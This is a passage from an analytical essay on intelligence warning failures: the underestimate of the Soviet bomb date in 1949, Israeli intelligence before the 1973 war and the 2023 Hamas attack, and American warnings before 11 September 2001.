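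More evidence did not always make the estimates more accurate. In a cover note to the July 1949 estimate, the State Department official R. Gordon Arneson wrote that it was the first backed by "positive reliable intelligence". The agencies now had proof that the Soviets were producing heavy water on a large scale. A plutonium reactor needs a material such as heavy water or graphite to slow its neutrons. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The agencies had not heard even a rumour of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor, although Arneson warned that they could not rule it out. The plutonium in the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

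### Who came closer?

Some people expected an even longer wait than the agencies did. Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American bomb, and in 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that they would need at least ten years even with complete blueprints. In Britain the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's agreed assessments, forecast in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951. This looks much better than the American estimate of mid-1953, but the committee may have meant it as the earliest possible date, in which case it was slightly later than the American equivalent. The committee also relied mainly on the supposed shortage of uranium, so its agreement with the Americans that 1949 was too early added little independent support.

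Vince Houghton acknowledges in *The Nuclear Spies* (reviewed in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, *Book Review Roundtable*) that several American scientists and diplomats predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. Officials largely ignored the scientists, partly because many of them wanted international control of atomic energy. Their forecast was better than the official one, but it is easy to find people who were right once the answer is known. American scientists had also nearly panicked during the war about a German lead that did not exist.

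Houghton attributes the official error mainly to how atomic intelligence was organised. During the war Groves ran a single effort against Germany, which Houghton thinks succeeded because it was centrally controlled. After the war the government dismantled that system, and weak agencies that were reluctant to share information failed to track the Soviet programme.

All three reviewers reject this. Timothy McDonnell points out that the Americans became sure Germany had no bomb only after they invaded and could question its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner argues that central control would have helped only if some agency had a better estimate that the others had not seen, and Houghton's own evidence suggests that none did. A powerful chief might have made everyone more confident in the wrong date. Nancy Gallagher suspects Groves and his allies encouraged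 the consensus because a long American monopoly supported their case against cooperating with the Soviets.

Houghton's view has some support, since months before the test a committee reviewing the Office of Reports and Estimates criticised the "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence. But better coordination would probably not have changed the estimated date. The calcium reports did reach the analysts, who discounted them, and the July 1949 estimate came from a joint committee of the State Department, the three armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. Gallagher's suspicion about motives is harder to test, since people with no stake in the policy also had a low opinion of Soviet industry.

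Groves's record on Germany also counts against an organisational explanation. His wartime team took the lack of evidence for a German bomb as a sign of good German security and remained worried until November 1944, when it found documents in Strasbourg. Within a few years, Groves had overestimated the German atomic programme and underestimated the Soviet one. Rovner notes that in a total war a false alarm about Germany did little harm, while a miss could have been disastrous. Groves and his team also admired German science, but he had no such respect for Soviet industry.

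### The system that detected the test

American aircraft found traces of the explosion even though forecasters thought a test was years away. Northrup and Rock describe how in "The Detection of Joe 1," a CIA journal article that uses the American nickname for the Soviet test. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army chief of staff, ordered the Army Air Forces to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world. In 1948, during American tests at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific, the Air Force showed that paper filters on aircraft could collect debris from a bomb. By the spring of 1949 weather planes were routinely carrying these filters over the north Pacific, where winds brought air from the Soviet Union.

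On 3 September a filter from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave a reading of 85 counts of radioactivity per minute. The threshold for an alert had been 100 counts until the end of July, but the Air Force had since lowered it to 50. Under the old threshold this reading would not have triggered an alert, although a second filter from the same plane soon gave 153, which would have. A chart from the previous day's intelligence briefing still showed 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test.

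This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The low alert threshold made sense because a false alarm led only to some extra flights and laboratory work.

The United States checked the evidence thoroughly before Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. In the CIA's *Report of Surveilance*, dated 9 September, Hillenkoetter listed volcanic activity and gases from the Hanford plant as possible sources of the radioactivity besides an atomic explosion in Asia. By 16 September aircraft had made 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Two American laboratories analysed the debris separately, and British planes found more of it north of Scotland. Different products of an explosion decay at different rates, so the scientists could estimate the date of the explosion from the proportions that remained.

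The detection programme's initial request for $30 million shrank to $12 million and then to $6 million. In mid-September 1949, when the debris was already in the laboratories, the military research board ordered a stop to further spending, and the Air Force had to persuade the board's chairman to withdraw the order.

Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had wanted the system to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor." It could detect a test only after the explosion, so it gave no warning that the Soviets were close to a bomb. But it limited how long the government could go on believing a wrong forecast.

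The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (October 1949) moved the presumed start of the Soviet programme from late 1945 to 1943. Analysts also inferred that a production reactor must have been running since about October 1948. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up a uranium committee even earlier, in April 1940, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, but the German invasion the next year halted the work.

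### How large was the error?

When members of Congress questioned Hillenkoetter on 17 October 1949, he said "I don't think we were taken by surprise" and described the error as a few months. He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date in the agencies' estimate. Senator Brien McMahon then read out the most probable date, mid-1953, and another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate." Mid-1953 is the better date to measure from, since the agencies themselves had told readers it was more likely.

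How much harm the error did is less clear. McDonnell notes that Truman commissioned a study of whether to speed up the American atomic programme in July 1949, before the Soviet test. The officials who wrote it favoured doing so, and described this as a continuation of earlier plans rather than a response to the Soviet bomb. Gallagher thinks the error did more harm to diplomacy. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, believed that the United States had time to find an "antidote" to atomic weapons before the Soviets had any, and saw little reason to compromise. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted a better offer.

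Underestimating the Soviets once also did not mean the agencies would do so again. In an April 1950 estimate, now at the National Security Archive, they expected the Soviets to have 100 bombs during 1953. Two years earlier, they had expected at most 50 in 1955, even if the first bomb came in 1950. Later American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles were also too high.

Rovner considers the case relevant to artificial intelligence because officials again have to judge threats from science they may not understand. However, the Soviets were repeating something the United States had already done, so their example is a better guide to how quickly a rival can catch up than to when a technology will first become possible.

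The forecast assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly because, as Arneson explained in his cover note, military planners also used the estimates and put "a premium on being safe." That precaution did not make up for the uranium and the stolen secrets that the analysts had left out of their calculations.

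## Why did Israeli intelligence play down war in 1973 and attack in 2023?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. The day before, Aman, the Israeli army's intelligence branch, had still rated the probability of war as low. On 7 October 2023, the Palestinian Islamist movement Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, and Aman gave no warning.

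David Kahn argued that the Americans could have foreseen Pearl Harbor only with sources they lacked, such as a spy near the top of the Japanese government. In 1973 Israel had a spy near the top of the Egyptian government, and by 2022 at the latest it had Hamas's plan of attack. A shortage of secret information therefore explains these two surprises less well than it explains Pearl Harbor.

### The Conception

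Israeli analysts in 1973 relied on an assumption that became known as the Conception. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise attack, it held that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. This made Egyptian air power the test for war on both fronts, so an analyst who saw no new Egyptian bombers could discount a Syrian tank build-up of any size.

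Much of the support for this view came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser. He offered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, in 1970, and became a close aide to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan supplied documents showing that Egypt's leaders thought they needed long-range bombers or missiles before they could fight. They had good reason, because Israel had destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in one morning in 1967.

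The Conception's predictions also held for a time. Sadat declared 1971 the "year of decision", and it passed without a war. In December 1972 Major General Eli Zeira, the new head of Aman, put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the Suez Canal at "close to zero", according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*.

By then Sadat had changed his mind. In October 1972 he told his generals that Egypt would fight with the weapons it had, and dismissed the war minister, who objected. He now wanted a limited war, in which his army would cross the canal, hold a strip of land under the cover of Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles, and force new negotiations. This plan did not require Egypt to defeat the Israeli air force. The analysts were right that Egypt could not win a full-scale war, but they wrongly took this to mean that it would not start a smaller one.

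### The false alarm of spring 1973

In April 1973 Marwan and other sources warned that Egypt would attack in the middle of May. Zeira thought this very unlikely. Lieutenant General David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was more worried, and the army went on a raised alert called Blue-White. It created new units earlier than planned, moved equipment closer to the fronts and stayed on alert until August, but Egypt did not attack. Writers often put the cost of the alert at about $10 million, though their figures vary.

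The episode strengthened Zeira's reputation and weakened Elazar's position, because in October Elazar would have to ask for another costly mobilisation on similar evidence. But the episode was poor evidence for the Conception, since the Foreign Office official in Betts's joke, who denied every prediction of war, would also have been right that spring. The warnings may not even have been wrong. Sadat later gave two accounts, saying in one that he had postponed a planned attack because of a Soviet-American summit and in the other that he had only been trying to mislead Israel.

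Elazar and Zeira also disagreed about what a low probability meant. In remarks published by Ynetnews, Elazar recalled that he had agreed war was unlikely but thought it more likely than at any time since 1967. He added that, in the army's terminology, "slim chances" meant that something would not happen. Neither man gave a number, so a listener could not tell whether their estimates were, for example, 2 and 5 per cent or 5 and 30 per cent.

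### The last weeks before the war

On 13 September 1973 Israeli pilots shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft. When Syria then massed troops near the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967, Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, thought the Syrians feared another Israeli strike or might retaliate on a small scale. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack. At the start of October Egypt moved large forces to the Suez Canal for what it called an exercise.

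Some junior officers saw the danger in 1973. On 1 and 3 October, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, gave his superior reports on Egyptian preparations for war, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts. Another officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

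Israeli aerial photographs taken on 4 October showed more troops and guns on the Egyptian side of the canal than ever before. That night the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Aman's confidence began to weaken on the morning of the 5th, but in its summary that day it still described war as of "low probability", and even "lower than low". It had a different innocent explanation for each country's build-up, and paid too little attention to how unlikely it was that both would happen in the same week by chance.

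Zeira could have looked for more evidence. The Agranat Commission criticised him for not using additional measures available to him, which later research identified as listening devices inside Egypt. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, believed the devices were switched on, so they were reassured when no alarming reports came from them.

Marwan gave the decisive warning late on 5 October, when he met the head of the Mossad in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack at sunset the next day. At about 4.30 a.m. Zeira notified the army that war would begin at 6 p.m., but it began at 2 p.m. Israel's small standing army depended on reservists, and its defence plans assumed that Aman would always give enough notice for an orderly call-up. Zeira had promised this notice, but the commission found that he had no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army had no detailed plan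 for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. Israel eventually drove back both attacks, but lost more than 2,500 soldiers.

### The commission and its critics

The government appointed the commission in November 1973, under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its interim report of April 1974, the commission blamed the surprise on "obdurate adherence" to the Conception, Aman's unjustified promise that it could give warning of war, and the analysts' failure to evaluate the many alarming reports they received. It also objected that only Aman assessed intelligence, so ministers had no other assessment to compare with Aman's.

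They called for the removal of Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's deputy for research. They thought Elazar should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of that week, and extensive mobilisation by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions remained unclear. They did not hold Meir or Dayan directly responsible, but the report still brought down the government, as the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* describes.

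Other analysts had seen the same reports as Zeira and drawn the opposite conclusion. In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003), the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski tried to explain the difference by the need for closure, which is the desire for any firm answer over uncertainty. People with a strong need for closure tend to seize on an early explanation and then stop considering alternatives. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski attribute this trait to Zeira and to Yona Bandman, his chief analyst on Egypt. Zeira believed that a good intelligence chief should give his commander an unambiguous estimate, and he discouraged subordinates who wanted to leave a question open.

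The commission's description of Zeira fits this account. It found him highly intelligent, very self-confident and ready to act as the final arbiter on intelligence in Israel. But he had held the post for only a year, and the Conception was older than that, so his personality cannot explain where Aman's judgement came from. It may explain why Aman did not revise that judgement in the last week before the war.

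Other writers give more credit to Egyptian deception. Egypt called up and released reservists about twenty times during 1973, so the mobilisation in October looked routine. It also hid its plans from its own army. On 4 October at least 93 per cent of Egyptian officers did not know a war was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. An Israeli listening to most of those officers would have heard men who believed they were on an exercise. The deception reinforced what analysts already believed, which is easier than persuading them of something new, but it could not account for the Soviet evacuation.

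In a 1993 memoir, Zeira argued that Israel's leaders had known the main facts and were responsible for the army's readiness, and that Marwan had been a double agent who misled Israel on Sadat's behalf. Bar-Joseph disagrees, and the last warning supports him, since an agent protecting the surprise had no obvious reason to reveal it half a day early. Zeira's supporters reply that the warning came too late and named the wrong hour. Even if they are right about Marwan, this only partly defends Zeira because, according to Bar-Joseph, Marwan had reported Sadat's change of policy months earlier, and Aman kept relying on documents he had supplied before the change.

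The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* questions whether the Conception deserves so much blame, and points out that nobody can plan operations without working assumptions. The Conception was a better assumption than most, because it specified what Egypt would need before going to war. The analysts erred by continuing to watch for bombers without asking often enough whether Sadat still thought he needed them.

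### The American judgement

Gomez notes that American agencies also judged that the Arab armies would not attack, despite evidence of military activity consistent with an attack. In May 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau had thought war by the autumn more likely than not if diplomacy remained stuck, but by the end of September it too was reassuring its readers. On 6 October the Watch Committee, the interagency group that had reviewed signs of war since 1950, found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive.

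In December 1973, the American agencies completed a review of their own work, *The Performance of the Intelligence Community Before the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*. It concluded that analysts had plentiful and often accurate information, but that their main conclusions were "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong. It blamed preconceptions, which official Israeli interpretations had reinforced, and a widespread belief that Arab armies were incapable of modern warfare. American officials had held similar beliefs about Japanese pilots in 1941 and Soviet engineers in 1945.

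The Americans made the same mistake without Zeira, which suggests that his personality was not essential to it. But this is weak evidence, because they gave so much weight to the Israeli view that their judgement was not independent.

### The belief that Hamas was deterred

The Israeli army's main investigations of the 2023 attack, published on 27 February 2025, describe a set of beliefs that resembled the Conception. The army believed that Hamas did not want a large war and that better living conditions in Gaza would make it less likely to start one. According to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, the army saw rockets as the main danger from Gaza and expected its high-tech border fence to stop most infiltrators, so it stationed fewer troops there. It also believed that Hamas would not attack without some early warning. As in 1973, commanders expected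 a warning and left themselves little protection if none came.

Evidence also supported these beliefs. Hamas had sought ceasefire arrangements and work permits, and it stayed out of Israel's fighting with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. FDD's *‘IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians’* (2025) reports that Aman regarded Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, as a pragmatist. The investigators now think that much of the restraint was deception. They also found that the army thought it had deterred Hamas in the 11-day war of May 2021, while Hamas came out of that war more confident.

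The army underestimated what Hamas could do as well as what it wanted. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that Southern Command's worst case was an infiltration by about 70 fighters at two places. About 5,000 people crossed the border. The investigators criticised analysts for concentrating on Hamas's intentions at the expense of its capabilities. Preparing for what Hamas could do would have been safer, but only if the army had also estimated that much more accurately.

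### The captured plan and the analysts who believed it

Hamas had planned an invasion for years. Its plan, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall", was to overrun the army division around Gaza and take hostages. Israeli intelligence obtained a version in 2018, according to Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, though some accounts say 2022. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, acknowledged after its own inquiry that it had not considered the plan a realistic threat (Michigan Public, 2025).

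In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then a senior operations officer, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nothing came of the order. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in October 2023, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks after the attack, although he had headed Aman and Southern Command.

Some junior staff took the plan seriously. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) collects their warnings. The clearest came from a sergeant known as "V" in Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit. Shortly before the attack, she wrote to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others that Hamas had forces trained to carry out the plan and was determined to do so. A lieutenant colonel replied to one of her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Young women soldiers who monitored the border cameras had also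 reported unusual training.

Writers disagree about how widespread such doubts were. Hanauer and Connell believe many working-level analysts and sentries judged the danger correctly, and attribute the surprise mainly to leaders who would not listen. The army's investigators found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". Bar-Joseph, quoted by Milshtein (2026) in *50 years and one day*, takes a view between these two. He says many people inside Aman gave warning in 1973 but Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong.

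The investigators' statement is defensible only if it refers to the day of the attack, because V had strategic warning of an invasion, though not of its date. Hanauer and Connell's conclusion that this was "not entirely an intelligence failure" is also doubtful. Several of the people who dismissed the warnings were intelligence officers, and an agency has still misjudged a threat if a sergeant identifies it correctly and her superiors overrule her.

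### The night of 6 October 2023

At about 9 p.m. on the night before the 2023 attack, Israeli officers learned that Hamas members in Gaza were activating Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers explained this and four other signs. They reasoned that similar things had happened before, and that Hamas might be nervous because leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting suggested that Israel was thinking of killing Hamas's leaders. In 1973 Aman had similarly explained the Syrian build-up as the behaviour of an enemy afraid of being attacked.

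Earlier SIM activations, including one about a year before the 2023 attack, had turned out to be exercises, according to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024). But the investigators learned that Hamas had planned to invade during the Jewish holidays in autumn 2022 and again at Passover in 2023, and had postponed the attack to prepare its forces better. The activation a year earlier may therefore have been a sign of a real attack that Hamas put off, though officers remembered it as a false alarm.

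Halevi did worry that night, but about smaller attacks. His notes, described by Israel Hayom (2026), show that he worried most about divers landing at Zikim Beach, north of Gaza, then about a single tunnel in the south. In 2022 Finkelman had predicted that Hamas could achieve surprise if Israel mistook its preparations for an exercise or for fear of an Israeli attack. He made both mistakes that night, when, by then head of Southern Command, he discussed the signs by telephone at about 3 a.m.

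The commanders decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division because they did not want Hamas to notice a change and realise that Israel was watching its phones. The investigators concluded that the army could have strengthened its defences without revealing its sources, and that it would probably have issued an alert if one person had seen all the information.

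A simple calculation shows why somebody needs to see all the signs together. Suppose that each of the five signs was twice as likely before an invasion as on any other night, and that the signs were independent. By Bayes' rule, each sign would double the odds of an invasion, so all five would multiply them by 32. A chance of 1 in 1,000 would become about 3 per cent, which is low but would justify waking a division. The real signs were not independent, since one exercise could have produced several of them, so the increase should have been smaller. But officers who find an innocent explanation for each sign in turn, and then forget about it, will not raise their estimate at all.

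### Why the reforms after 1973 did not help enough

After the Agranat report, Israel strengthened research in the Mossad and the foreign ministry to end Aman's monopoly on assessment. Aman also set up a small review unit, often called the devil's advocate unit, to argue the contrary case. Its Israeli nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. The unit's staff could read the evidence and send senior officials papers that challenged the prevailing view.

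The unit still existed in 2023, but nothing it wrote made senior officers reconsider the army's beliefs about Gaza. The army's investigators found that nobody had made a meaningful attempt to question those beliefs, and they recommended creating a mechanism for doing so.

One likely reason is that everyone knows it is a devil's advocate's job to disagree. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups produced more and better ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Aman had sincere dissenters in 2023, such as V, but according to Hanauer and Connell, they had no formal place in the assessment process, and a rigid hierarchy discouraged dissent, particularly from women. A separate unit may even have made matters worse if other analysts thought that questioning assumptions was its job rather than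 theirs, although nobody has shown that this happened.

Having more agencies helped only if they made different mistakes, but the Shin Bet and Aman both had Hamas's invasion plan and dismissed it. Israel's leaders had told the agencies to concentrate on Iran, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and the West Bank, which left fewer people to look for evidence against the shared view of Hamas.

The army had also replaced one source of false confidence with another. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), retired Major General Roni Numa, who led an outside review of how the army handled Jericho Wall, blamed reliance on technology. Unit 8200 focused on senior Hamas leaders and chose not to follow lower-ranking commanders, so it missed the briefings that spread from dozens of men to thousands in the last day. Milshtein recalls that shortly before the attack, senior officials marked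 the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war with speeches about how much intelligence work had improved.

The reforms may still have been useful, since the review unit or the other agencies may have corrected mistakes in the fifty years between the two disasters. There is no public count of such cases. The second failure does make it harder to blame the first on a few unsuitable individuals. Aman had different leaders and faced a different enemy in 2023, yet it again explained away signs of an attack because it believed it knew what the enemy wanted.

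### The missing inquiry

The army's investigators examined their own institution and did not assign personal responsibility. Numa's panel could examine only the military, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister during the attack, opposed a state commission of inquiry, for which the president of the Supreme Court would choose the members. His coalition instead promoted a bill for a committee with political appointees, but did not enact it before the election of October 2026.

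On 25 November 2026 the new parliament voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary vote for a bill to create a state commission (The Jerusalem Post, *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*). The bill must pass three more readings. The commission would have five members and would cover the period from August 2014 to January 2026. It would have to publish an interim report within a year of being established (Al-Monitor, *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*, 2026). The Agranat Commission published its interim report less than six months after the 1973 war began. More than three years after the Hamas attack, no comparable inquiry has started work, and the best evidence about why intelligence agencies failed to warn of the attack still comes largely from the agencies themselves.

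## Was 11 September 2001 a failure to warn or a failure to act?

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist organisation led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA had warned about al-Qaeda all summer, whereas Israeli intelligence had called war unlikely until the eve of the 1973 attack. The CIA's director, George Tenet, later told the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, that "the system was blinking red". Some people therefore blame the leaders who heard the warnings, while others answer that the warnings gave leaders nothing to act on.

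### The estimates of the 1990s

In July 1995, American intelligence agencies predicted in a National Intelligence Estimate that terrorists would attack the United States, including on its own soil. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, they listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the likely targets, and thought the greatest danger came from loose, temporary groups. The Commission considers the estimate an excellent summary of what the agencies then knew, although it left out al-Qaeda, which had existed since 1988.

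In 1996 and 1997 the agencies learned that bin Laden commanded his own terrorist group, which had already taken part in attacks on Americans. The 1997 update of the national estimate on terrorism did not discuss this. It mentioned bin Laden in three sentences of its six pages, once as a "terrorist financier", and did not mention al-Qaeda. The agencies completed no other national estimate on terrorism before 11 September 2001.

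Analysts wrote good papers on narrower subjects, but nobody made them settle how large the threat was. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, described one school of thought that saw al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months, and another that saw it as the leading edge of radical Islam. A few months before the attacks, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, because most terrorism was not catastrophic. He was right about the base rate, as was the Foreign Office official who denied every prediction of war, but a low base rate did not rule out a catastrophic attack.

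Officials had also thought about aircraft as weapons. In 1998 the agencies received reports of a plot to fly a plane full of explosives into an American city, and of Libyans who hoped to crash one into the World Trade Center. They could not corroborate either report. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, considered a suicide hijacking and judged it unlikely. Like the Israeli analysts of 1973, they relied on a theory of what the enemy wanted. They reasoned that al-Qaeda would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, which it could not do after crashing the plane.

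### The alert before the millennium

In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings there. Soon afterwards an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to blow up Los Angeles airport. The threat now had a date, a target and an identified suspect, and the FBI, which usually shared almost nothing, passed on so much information that some reached local police and airport managers. Ressam's arrest dominated television news for a week, and worried citizens called FBI offices in large numbers.

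The 9/11 Commission calls the alert at the end of 1999 the one period when the whole government seemed to act together against terrorism. It partly credits existing fears of computer failures at the New Year. The alarm had faded by January 2000, when the CIA followed several suspected al-Qaeda members to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, then lost them in Bangkok and made little effort to find them again. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit thought his overworked staff might have let up after the holiday alert.

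### The summer of 2001

The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* recounts that threat reports rose sharply in the spring of 2001 and again in June and July. In March Clarke told Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that he thought al-Qaeda had cells in the United States. In May an anonymous caller told an American embassy that bin Laden's supporters were planning an attack with explosives in the United States, but nobody could corroborate the tip. Other reports concerned Israel, Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Italy. By late June the agencies expected "spectacular" attacks with many casualties, and Clarke wrote that analysts at four agencies shared his view that a major attack was likely in July.

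These warnings contained little about the time, place, target or method. Most pointed to attacks overseas, where al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and the destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000. The agencies with the most intelligence on al-Qaeda worked mainly abroad, while the FBI's head of counterterrorism said he had only two analysts studying threats from bin Laden. When a report named no place, officials presumed that the attack would again be overseas. Few people were looking for threats inside the United States, so the shortage of reports about them was weak evidence of safety.

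The United States responded energetically abroad. On 21 June the military put American troops in six countries on their highest alert, and the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain. The United States also closed its embassy in Yemen and helped launch operations involving 20 countries against al-Qaeda cells. At home, the FBI told police forces and federal agencies on 2 July that it had no information indicating a credible threat of an attack in the United States, but could not rule one out. Three days later the CIA briefed officials from several domestic agencies, who recalled being told not to send the information to their field offices. An immigration official asked for a summary she could share but never received one.

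Clarke and others had particularly feared an attack on the Fourth of July, but none came. In mid-July new reports suggested that bin Laden had delayed his plans, perhaps by two months, but had not given them up. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wondered whether the threats were a trick to study American reactions. On 27 July Clarke told Rice that the surge of reports had stopped, but urged her to keep readiness high because another source expected the attack in a few months. A week later the agencies advised that the threat would probably continue indefinitely.

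Unlike Israeli intelligence after the false alarm of spring 1973, they did not treat the quiet as proof that the danger had passed. But they could not give a new date to prepare for, and an open-ended alert is hard to sustain. The 9/11 Commission could not establish whether the July warnings had anything to do with the plot, so those warnings cannot simply be counted as correct forecasts that came early.

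### The brief of 6 August

President George W. Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA responded on 6 August with an article called "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" in the President's Daily Brief, a short digest for a handful of senior officials. The article was the brief's 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first about an attack in the United States.

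The analysts wrote that bin Laden had wanted to attack the United States since 1997, that he prepared operations years in advance, and that al-Qaeda members had lived in the country. They noted suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks". They gave no date or target, and did not suggest that hijackers might use a plane as a weapon. The only hijacking plot they described, which was meant to free prisoners, came from an uncorroborated 1998 report.

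Two of the analysts wanted to convey that the threat was current and serious. Bush told the Commission that he had read the article as history and was heartened that the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations related to bin Laden. The CIA got that figure from the FBI, and nobody checked what the investigations involved. A version sent to a wider group of officials the next day left out the reference to hijackings. The White House held no meeting about the article, and the Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed an al-Qaeda attack in the United States again before 11 September.

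### The leads on individual plotters

Meanwhile the CIA and the FBI had information about several people connected with the plot.

| Lead | What officials knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the hijackers | By March 2000 the CIA had reports that Mihdhar held an American visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | The CIA asked for them to go on the State Department's watchlist only in August 2001 |
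| The Phoenix memo, July 2001 | An FBI agent in Arizona suspected that bin Laden was sending students to American flying schools | No manager at FBI headquarters saw it before the attacks |
| Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student | He knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747, and local agents suspected a hijacking | After his arrest in August, FBI headquarters would not seek a warrant to search his computer |
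| Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the plot's organiser | In June 2001 a source reported that he was recruiting people to go to the United States for bin Laden | Nobody connected him with reports about a planner called "Mukhtar", even after a cable in August gave that as his nickname |

None of these leads described the plot. The agent who wrote the Phoenix memo was worried about bombs on aircraft, and the Commission doubts that his memo would have exposed the hijackers. Mihdhar and Hazmi were a better opportunity because they were using their real names. But the FBI analyst who requested the search marked it "routine", which allowed 30 days, and it went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The Commission thinks a larger effort might have found them, with luck, and that detaining them could have derailed the attack.

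Moussaoui's case came closest to a tactical warning. An FBI supervisor in Minneapolis told an agent at headquarters that he wanted to keep a hijacked plane from hitting the World Trade Center, but the agent dismissed the idea. Tenet heard about Moussaoui on 23 August in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but saw no link to al-Qaeda and considered it the FBI's case.

### Who failed to act?

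The case against the leaders begins with how much they were told. Bush's daily briefs contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden between his inauguration and 10 September. A week before the attacks, Clarke asked Rice whether the government was serious about al-Qaeda, and challenged her to imagine the day after the group had killed hundreds of Americans. Neither President Clinton nor Bush had retaliated for the attack on the *Cole*. Thomas Pickard, the acting FBI director, said that Attorney General John Ashcroft told him he did not want to hear about the threats any more, which Ashcroft denies. Despite many reports mentioning aircraft, the FAA did not tighten security at checkpoints or on board.

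The leaders' defenders can reply that nobody told the leaders what to stop. The FBI's head of counterterrorism had expected an attack on 4 July but found the information "nebulous". Clarke himself admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it immediately. He also thought that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens of thousands of threat reports.

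The vagueness of the warnings cannot fully explain why domestic agencies failed to act, because a fleet was moved out of Bahrain in response to vague warnings. Agencies working overseas had experience with such threats and standard ways of responding. Domestic agencies had no plan for responding, and nobody told them to make one.

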